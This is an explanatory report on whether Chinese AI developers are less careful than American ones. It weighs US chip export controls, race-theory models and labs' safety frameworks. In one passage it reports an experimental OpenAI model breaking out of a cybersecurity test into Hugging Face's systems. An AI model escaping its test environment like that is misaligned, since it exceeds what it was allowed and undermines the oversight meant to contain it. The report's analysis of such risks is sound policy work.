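# Are Chinese AI developers less safe than American ones? The evidence behind slowing only one side

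## What selective slowing is and why relative safety matters to it

Selective slowing is a policy of holding back some AI developers while others continue. The United States does this to Chinese companies, mainly by restricting exports of the chips that advanced AI needs, and leaves American companies free to continue. The usual alternative is mutual restraint, in which rival developers or states slow down or accept limits together.

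One of several reasons supporters give for slowing only China is that Chinese developers take less care than American ones, so the world runs less risk if they fall behind. The general form of this claim, the comparative-risk premise, is that the developers a policy slows are more dangerous than those it leaves free to continue. Much of this depends on facts, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether a model helps would-be attackers. But the evidence is patchy, and many of the people who collect it have a stake in the answer.

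### The developers on each side

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A general-purpose model can do many different jobs, such as writing software, summarising a contract or operating a web browser. The main American frontier developers are Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Llama) and xAI (Grok).

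China's field is more crowded. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, is the best known abroad. Its R1 model of January 2025 alarmed investors so much that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had the largest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). The large internet companies Alibaba (whose Qwen models developers use around the world), Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) also train frontier models. The field also includes the younger firms Moonshot (maker of Kimi), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun. Most estimates put the best Chinese models only months behind the best American ones.

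"Chinese developers" therefore covers at least nine companies with different owners, products and practices. A finding about DeepSeek is weak evidence about Tencent, and xAI's record is likewise weak evidence about Anthropic.

### Why chips are the lever

Training a frontier model takes skilled people, data, good methods and an enormous amount of computation. Methods spread through published papers and engineers who change jobs, and anyone can copy data. The chips that provide the computation are harder to move unnoticed. They are physical and expensive, and very few firms can produce them. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and factories in Taiwan make them with machines from a few suppliers, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. A government with influence over those firms can limit how much computing power a foreign laboratory has to train and run models.

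The effect could be large. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 Rhodium Group analysis by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms. It estimates that strict enforcement, including an end to smuggling and to the current export licences, would raise the American advantage in 2027 from about sixfold to twelvefold. The advantage after that depends heavily on how many chips China learns to make for itself.

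### Export controls from October 2022 to December 2026

The controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, issued its first rule on advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). BIS tightened the rule a year later. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says the controls have expanded steadily since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

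US export policy changed repeatedly in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that also covered the weights of certain advanced closed models (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who holds them can use to run it). The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the scheme. It had already stopped exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to fit under the limits for China, but it let them resume three months after stopping them, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

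A larger relaxation followed in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China and Macau. Among other conditions, the maker can sell China no more than half the volume it ships to American users, and buyers must prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The most important chip affected was Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind its Blackwell line.

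The licensing figures don't show how much hardware then reached China. The administration approved exports of 879,000 chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that sellers had asked to ship, according to congressional data in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000, Alibaba's 75,000 and Baidu's 43,000. But in July a Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Sales later rose to $2.4 billion in Nvidia's third quarter. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips, although it still had permission, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

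Some Chinese developers could rent chips in data centres abroad, notably in Southeast Asia, instead of importing them. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, which is small by frontier standards. Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

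Restricted chips also reach China through smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there. Part of the evidence is that China reports 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Some of that gap has an innocent explanation, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, and the category includes ordinary servers. But the machines that came through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of about $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is hard to explain unless they contained AI chips. The total is less certain than the existence of the trade, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December.

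Congress may soon go further. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding several chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three of them. The AI Overwatch Act would bar chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for chips sent abroad, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's objection to all three in July. As of early December, none of the three is law.

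### Other reasons for the same policy

The US government does not justify these controls by claiming that Chinese laboratories are careless. When it announced the November rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS appealed to national security and wrote nothing about how Chinese companies test their models. The rule applies to customers based on where they are headquartered, so a careful Chinese developer needs the same licence as a reckless one, while reckless American developers are not targeted. This would be an odd design if the aim were to slow whichever developers are less careful.

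Of the arguments for slowing Chinese AI developers, only the one based on the comparative-risk premise depends on their being less careful than American developers. If both were equally careful, the military argument would still hold. Better safety work in China might even strengthen the case for denying it chips, because an army gains more from a reliable AI system than from an erratic one. The argument against authoritarian power would also hold, since AI that does what it is told is useful to a state that wants to watch and control its citizens.

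Another argument is easily confused with the premise because it also concerns safety. Rhodium Group attributes it to Anthropic and to many who favour tough controls: AI that builds its own successors may be dangerous enough to justify limits on the pace of frontier development, but the United States can slow down only if China does too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a proposal along these lines in September 2026. This argument relies on China being close behind, so it would be just as strong if Chinese developers were as careful as American ones.

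Relative safety is a fairly minor issue for someone concerned with the military balance, but it matters far more to someone who fears accidents, misuse by criminals, or loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Such harms would spread beyond the country where they began. If the developers left free were the more dangerous ones, the policy would favour the wrong side for these risks.

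### Four things that "safe" can mean

People who call one developer safer than another may be referring to its promises, its practices, its models' behavior, or how much harm it could cause. A developer can be safer in one of these senses but not in another, and this happens more often than one might expect.

Promises are the easiest to find. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. For instance, a company might promise not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until it has stronger safeguards. The level of ability that triggers such a step is called a capability threshold.

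Conduct is whether the company does any of this. The central practice is the dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model could help with serious harm or act beyond human control. For example, evaluators might place a model in a sealed-off computer network and tell it to break into a protected machine. A developer can run such a test badly. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. A company that publishes nothing, on the other hand, may test thoroughly in private, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

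Model behaviour is what the finished product does when somebody uses it, such as whether it refuses to help with a cyberattack, and whether it still refuses after a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. Part of what users see comes from guardrails, the filters and monitors that a provider runs around a model it hosts. For example, a separate program might read every message sent to a chatbot and block one that asks how to grow anthrax. Testing a model through the company's own service therefore tests the model and its guardrails together, while testing a downloaded model tests the model alone. If a comparison tests an American model through its company's service and a Chinese model as a download, the difference in results may have little to do with how carefully either company trained its model.

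A model's potential harm depends on how capable it is and who can get hold of it. A weak model that answers anything may be less dangerous than a strong one that nearly always refuses. Open weights, which are model parameters published for download, widen access because anyone can run and modify them. Once Alibaba has released a Qwen model this way, a user can retrain it to stop refusing, and Alibaba cannot take it back. Open weights can also help defenders. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the break-in because commercial American ones had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions people give it, which the developer's promises and tests of the model alone will not reveal.

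### Who produces the evidence

Evidence about what developers promise comes from their own frameworks and from the laws and agreements that bind them. Universities and non-profit groups count what companies disclose and ask experts to grade the companies. This measures promises well, but it covers conduct only as far as companies make it public. Government institutes, private evaluators and the developers themselves test how models behave. Evidence about accidents and misuse comes from company reports, journalism, court filings and a few outside investigations, so a developer that admits its failures can look worse than one that hides them. Most estimates of capability and chip supplies come from research firms.

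Most producers of this evidence have a stake in the debate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. Anthropic argues for tighter controls on companies that compete with it, and Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips, has argued against them. On the Chinese side, state-backed laboratories and the models' own developers do much of the testing.

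## When slowing the less careful developer lowers total risk

How much it matters which side is less safe depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from whoever first builds a decisive AI system, slowing one side helps only when that side is the more dangerous one. If every developer is a separate source of danger, slowing the safer side can help too. Two simple models show the difference, using illustrative numbers that are not estimates for real American or Chinese developers.

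### If only the first developer matters

Suppose that some developer eventually builds an AI system powerful enough to settle what happens next, perhaps because it can block every rival project. Only the winner's care then matters. Let q be the chance that the side left free gets there first. If it does, it causes a catastrophe with probability a. If the slowed side gets there first, it causes one with probability b. Total risk is

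q·a + (1 − q)·b

Suppose chip controls raise q from 0.7 to 0.9. If a is 10% and b is 20%, total risk falls from 13% to 11%. If a is 20% and b is 10%, it rises from 17% to 19%. As long as a and b stay fixed, the change in total risk equals the increase in q multiplied by a − b, so tighter controls make the effect bigger but can't turn a harmful policy into a helpful one. The controls therefore lower total risk only if the developer they slow is the less careful one.

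National averages can mislead here because the probability moves from the slowed side to particular companies, whose risk may differ from their country's average. If all of it goes to one American developer with a 25% risk in the first example, total risk rises from 13% to 14%, even though American developers averaged 10% before the controls and Chinese developers averaged 20%.

A bigger problem is that a and b probably won't stay fixed. In the unfavourable case, a starts at 20% and b at 10%. If a longer lead makes the free side careful enough to bring a below about 17.8%, total risk falls even though the premise was false when the policy began. In the favourable case, the whole benefit disappears if a rises from 10% to 12.2%.

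### If each developer is a separate danger

Plenty of harms don't wait for a winner. A terrorist could get help with a pathogen from the second-best model, and an AI system could escape control at a company that was never going to finish first. If each side can cause a catastrophe independently of the other, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

With a at 8% and b at 6%, total risk is 13.5%. Suppose slowing cuts b to 3%, because a developer with fewer chips builds weaker systems. The total drops to 10.8%, even though the slowed developer was already the safer one. So in this model, the slowed developer doesn't have to be the less careful one for total risk to fall. Which developer is less careful still matters for priorities, since halving a instead would have lowered the total to 9.8%.

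Side effects can outweigh that gain. Suppose the slowed side learns to make its own chips and b returns to 6%, while the free side becomes less careful because it feels safe from competition, and a rises to 10%. Total risk is then 15.4%, higher than with no policy. Even if b stays at 3%, the benefit is gone once a reaches just under 11%.

These results also depend on the two sides failing independently. Developers copy each other's methods, and if both rely on the same flawed safety technique, they may fail in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, the safer side fails only when the riskier side does, and total risk is the larger of a and b. With 8% and 6%, total risk is 8%, and cutting the 6% to 3% doesn't lower it. The case for slowing one side would then again need the premise that it is the riskier one.

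Loss of control over a system far ahead of all others fits the first model fairly well, while criminal misuse fits the second. The value of a lead depends heavily on which model applies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows this by simulating two countries working towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with the follower starting six months behind. In the simulation, more capable systems are more dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces the danger. Gan includes a version of the premise by assuming that the follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's does at full speed. The table gives the probability of a catastrophe anywhere.

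| | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Both countries run to completion | Both run to completion, and the follower's safety knowledge grows twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% | 94% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research | 29% | 94% | 62% |

The absolute risk figures mean little, because Gan takes the key inputs, including a 75% chance of catastrophe for the leader on its own, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The pattern is more useful. A year of caution by the leader lowers the risk a great deal if the leader's arrival protects everyone, but very little if a careless follower then goes through the same development. In the second case, the leader's pause or a more careful follower alone lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%, but the two together lower it to 62%.

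### What a lead does to care

Gan also simulates something close to chip controls, using the version in which danger ends with the first arrival. If the follower's research capacity grows half as fast, the follower needs 13.3 months instead of 12 to catch a leader that has stopped. If the leader still pauses only 12 months, the risk of catastrophe falls only from 29% to 28%. If the leader pauses as long as it can without losing the lead, the risk falls to 24%. So roughly three-quarters of the benefit depends on the leader spending the extra time on safety.

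A leader that slows down with a rival close behind can increase the total risk. One rule in the simulation caps the risk the leader may take each month. If nobody else is racing, the rule lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. If the follower is racing, it raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the leader spends longer at the most dangerous stage and the follower catches up. This is a good reason to want a lead, provided the leader intends to use it to be careful.

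*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives conditions under which a leader would do so voluntarily. Its model is a version of the first one above in which the teams choose how much risk to take. Each team has some capability and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus s, wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

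If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice of safety level, s, depends only on enmity, e, and on its lead over the second team, which Armstrong and colleagues write as Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader picks that level, or complete safety if Δ/e is above 1.

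With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Widening the lead to 0.45 lowers that chance to 25%. Cutting enmity to 0.4 instead has the same effect. But if the policy that widens the lead also raises enmity to 0.9, the chance returns to 50%.

In this model, slowing the team in second place lowers risk whatever the teams' safety cultures are like. All the teams want the same things and fear disaster equally, and the leader is careful because its lead gives it room to be. Reducing the number of competitors also helps. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 and enmity at 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 90% chance of disaster with five teams and 80% with two. Controls that pushed several Chinese developers out of the race might therefore reduce risk somewhat even if those developers were no more careless than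 the rest.

### Laggards that gamble

In that model, the team in second place never gains by gambling, because the leader can always adjust its safety level to keep the lead. Real races involve more luck. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge of a technology grows by chance over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that hurts both states.

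Whether the laggard deploys early or waits depends on how hostile the rivalry is and how good its inferior technology is. If hostility is moderate, or the technology has little chance of winning, the laggard waits, so a race with a clear leader is safer than a tie. In a bitter rivalry, a laggard with a decent chance of winning deploys early, since waiting probably means losing. The leader may then hurry too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Under those conditions, a tie is safer than a clear lead.

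This makes a partly effective slowdown look unwise. Controls that leave a hostile rival slightly behind might make it reckless, though it might stop competing if they left it hopelessly behind. Most estimates put the best Chinese models only months behind, so the risk of recklessness deserves to be taken seriously. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating their results as general advice to widen or narrow gaps. In their model greater hostility never lowers the risk of disaster, and they think reducing hostility may work better than changing who is ahead. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a bargain in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for being ahead is large, the bargain can prevent a race only for some sizes of gap.

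Safer technology doesn't always reduce the danger either. In one low-hostility example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, both states hold back at first if deploying their most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%. Once safety research lowers that risk below about 17%, neither holds back, and the total risk can be higher than before. We therefore can't reliably infer a or b from a developer's technical progress on safety.

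There is limited experimental support for the idea that developers take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. A safe move took a player forward one step. An unsafe move took them one and a half steps and paid more, but raised their own chance of a setback. Players who were behind chose unsafe moves more often than players who were ahead. However, the results did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a shared catastrophe would hurt both. The firmest result was that players were more likely to choose an unsafe move just after their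 opponent had made one.

### How one side's carelessness spreads

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also describes this kind of imitation, in a theoretical model. It extends the model by Armstrong and colleagues so that the weaker side can win by luck. When one state minds a disaster less, it cuts safety to go faster, and its more careful rival cuts safety in response. A careless competitor can therefore raise a as well as b, even if it never wins, which strengthens the case for slowing the careless side, if there is one. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies might be the careless ones, but they infer this from research on how governments view military casualties, and the assumption may not hold for AI developers.

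A race is safer when its outcome depends more on luck, because cutting corners then does less to help a side win. If a small advantage in performance nearly guarantees victory, each side has a strong reason to trade safety for speed. Knowing a rival's progress can raise or lower the risk. Two states that discover a wide gap between them tend to compete less, but two that discover they are level may drop their precautions to get ahead. So a policy that keeps each side uncertain about the other's progress could change how careful they are without changing who is ahead or by how much.

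Emery-Xu and colleagues also connect the two simple models with a variable for how much the loser's safety counts. It ranges from a race in which only the winner can cause a disaster to one in which both sides' precautions matter equally. Moving towards equal weight makes both sides less careful, because each side's precautions slow it down just as much but protect against a smaller part of the danger. If enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows how capable it is, going all the way to equal weight can cut the safety level that each chooses by as much as 45%. The second model is therefore more dangerous both because either side can cause a disaster and because each has less reason to be careful.

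### A country's lead is not a company's lead

Most of these models treat each country as a single player. But the United States has several competing frontier developers, and a company that is a year ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of its nearest American rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three laboratories racing with no foreign rival. They get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the research effort that was best for the three together, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% are again assumptions, but the contrast still shows why a national lead may go unused. A lead gives American developers as a group more room for care, but none of them gains by slowing down alone.

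Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are somewhat more hopeful about voluntary restraint. In their model, two profit-seeking firms face a shared risk of disaster whenever the more advanced one gets too far ahead of what safety research can handle. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high enough, the leader races up to a point, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, while the follower keeps racing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

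In that setting, the follower adds no danger while it remains behind, so slowing it could help only by changing what the leader does. The model gives both firms the same top speed, so it doesn't directly cover chip controls, but a slower follower would presumably take longer to end the leader's pause. The leader also has to be able to see its rival's progress. When firms can hide their progress for a while, restraint is harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

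### What the evidence has to supply

Knowing which real developer is more careful isn't enough to tell which one poses more risk. That also depends on how dangerous each developer's systems would be without precautions, and how much of that danger its precautions remove. In the second model's starting values, the American side's systems would carry a 20% risk without precautions, and its precautions remove 60% of that, which leaves 8%. The Chinese side's weaker systems would carry an 8% risk, and its precautions remove a quarter of that, which leaves 6%. The American side therefore poses more risk even though it is more careful. If the Chinese side caught up in capability without improving its precautions, its risk would rise to 15%.

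So the evidence has to compare how careful developers are when their models are equally capable. A model's refusal to explain how to make a weapon is weak evidence of its developer's care if the model couldn't have explained it anyway. A fair comparison would test American and Chinese models of similar ability in the same way. It would also look at what each developer did before release, since a model can behave well even if its developer never checked whether it would.

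Capability should be measured separately from precautions, because it determines how much danger precautions could remove. In deciding whether to slow only one side, today's capability gap matters less than the gap that controls would create. The effect of controls depends mainly on how much they change the chance of finishing first in the first model, and on how much they reduce the harm the slowed side's systems could do, and for how long, in the second.

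The form of release affects both quantities. A company can count its guardrails among its precautions only if it hosts the model itself and doesn't publish the weights. Chip controls don't affect models that are already public, so if much of b comes from criminals using open weights, slowing the developer will reduce future risk but not the risk from past releases. Open publication can also help a follower catch up, so an American company that publishes its methods may lose some of the time the controls gained.

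How each side will react is probably the hardest thing to measure. Comparing today's developers gives a and b before the policy takes effect, but the formulas need their values afterwards. American companies might use a longer lead for testing, or for racing each other. Chinese companies short of chips might cut their safety work first, or they might build weaker models that pose less risk. In the first model's favourable example, an increase in a of little more than two percentage points was enough to eliminate the benefit, and nobody can currently measure a developer's risk of catastrophe that precisely.

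## What American developers have promised and what binds them

The five main American frontier developers have all published safety frameworks. These began as voluntary promises, but California and the European Union have since made part of their content compulsory. Meanwhile, several of the companies have loosened their boldest promise, to stop work on a model if they couldn't make it safe.

### How a framework works

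Each company first chooses which risks to cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all cover biological and chemical weapons and the automation of AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for cyberattacks, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind set them for models that could undermine human control. Under OpenAI's published test, a risk qualifies only if AI could plausibly kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, in a way that the tools of 2021 did not allow. OpenAI must also be able to measure the AI ability behind the risk, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

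The company then sets a capability threshold for each risk. In biology, a model reaches High, the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds, if it gives meaningful help to someone with only basic training who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's threshold is similar and covers models that help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Google DeepMind's is vaguer and covers models that help "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add to the expected harm "at severe scale".

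Dangerous-capability evaluations measure how close a model is to the threshold. Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before a new model's first release outside the company, and repeats it for later versions that are substantially more capable. Because a model can improve between assessments, the company also sets an alert threshold that the model should reach before the real one. It tries to test models with the extra software and computing power that a determined user might add.

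A model that crosses the threshold needs two kinds of safeguard. One limits what users can do with it, for example through refusal training, guardrails, and identity checks for customers who want fewer restrictions. The other protects the weights, because anyone who stole them could remove the other safeguards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe security using a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation. Level 2 should stop opportunistic professional hackers, and level 4 should stop most operations by the most capable states.

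Each company has its own process for deciding whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose, the board and a separate body of trustees must also approve it. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the think tank GovAI complains that the company doesn't reveal who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

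Anthropic also promises more outside review than Google DeepMind does. It publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and shows the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. If a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information, Anthropic must give the unredacted version to an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company.

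### What happens when AI automates AI research

AI research is a useful domain for comparing the three policies, because Anthropic has already announced that it has met its threshold there.

| Developer | Where the line is | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation | Pursue much stronger security, log and monitor critical development work, test its models for dangerous tendencies, publish the findings |
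| OpenAI, High | The model is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Tighten security |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Review safeguards before release or high-risk internal use; level 3 security recommended |
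| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | Review safeguards as above; level 4 security recommended, for the whole industry |

Only OpenAI promises to halt development, and the threshold that would trigger the halt is far off. If AI progressed three times faster than in 2024, OpenAI could continue development with tighter security. Anthropic would probably have crossed its own threshold by then, but it could continue too. This comparison is rough because the two companies measure speed against different baselines. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse or misbehaviour before it deploys a model that could speed up progress this much, but not before it develops the model further.

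Anthropic disclosed on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The disclosure came in an amendment to its share prospectus, where false statements carry legal liability, and Zinner could find no separate announcement. Anthropic based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic has not published enough of the evidence behind it.

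METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provided an outside check on an earlier judgment by reading the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's own figures implied progress at 1.97 times the baseline rate, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made. This was real scrutiny, and the public disagreement it produced shows that even a numerical threshold leaves much room for judgment.

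Anthropic promises to delay developing a model that meets the threshold only in certain competitive situations. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It is no longer bound to delay once it stops believing it has a significant lead. If competitors do have such models and all of them can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay development until it can match their precautions.

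The first of these promises commits a developer to use a lead for safety, and the case for a lead depends on developers doing that. But the competitors include OpenAI and Google, so slowing only Chinese developers won't trigger the promise while an American rival is close behind. The second promise depends on every competitor at that level being careful, so a single careless one, Chinese or American, would release Anthropic from it.

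### The Seoul commitments and the spread among American companies

Safety frameworks spread through an agreement at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. The American signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Chinese signatories were Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI.

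METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve of the twenty signatories as having published a safety policy by December 2025. Nine of the twelve are American, and the American signatories missing from the list are IBM and Inflection. None of the three Chinese signatories is on it. Judged only by publication, the American companies kept the Seoul promise much better than the Chinese ones.

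The companies kept the rest of their promise less well. METR found that only eight of the twelve policies included conditions for halting development, and xAI's and Amazon's were among the four without them. The policies also covered different dangers. Meta's policy at that time covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control or automated AI research. Its thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model might stay below them if other tools offered the same help.

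xAI did cover loss of control, and it relied more than most on numerical scores in standard tests. Such scores are easy for outsiders to check, but they can miss dangers the tests weren't built to find. It also described its thresholds and procedures as ones that it "may utilize", which hardly amounts to a promise. On paper, xAI's policy was further from Anthropic's than a single label such as "American developers" would suggest.

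### Weaker promises to pause

In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. The companies' documents support much of the reviewers' conclusion, though the changes differ in kind and size.

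Anthropic made the clearest break with its earlier promises. Its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In 2024 it still promised "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from a stricter list of recommendations for the whole industry. The company writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

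Anthropic's reason for the change is that total risk depends on every developer. If careful companies stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen when it made the change. Anthropic (2026) explains in its history of the policy that a later revision made explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification does little to replace the old commitment.

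Until April 2025, OpenAI promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk", as Fortune (2025) reported. Its new policy allows it to release a model rated High if the safeguards are sufficient. This change is smaller than it sounds, because the old rating took safeguards into account and the new one measures what the model could do without them. More importantly, OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. It says it would first confirm that the rival's release had changed the risks, and would publicly admit that it was adjusting its requirements.

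OpenAI's policy still includes a promise to "halt further development" at the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. It has since released models under the Astra name. The policy permits such releases once the safeguards exist, but OpenAI sets the standard for them and judges whether it has met that standard.

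Google DeepMind's original policy, from May 2024, allowed for pausing development or deployment if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, but it also allowed other responses. Under the current version, safeguards against misuse are "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". Security is still a condition for developing a model further, but the company can accept a lower level if it matches what others apply to similar models. The company argues that some precautions do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them. Meta previously promised to "stop development" of a model that reached its critical threshold if it couldn't reduce the risk.

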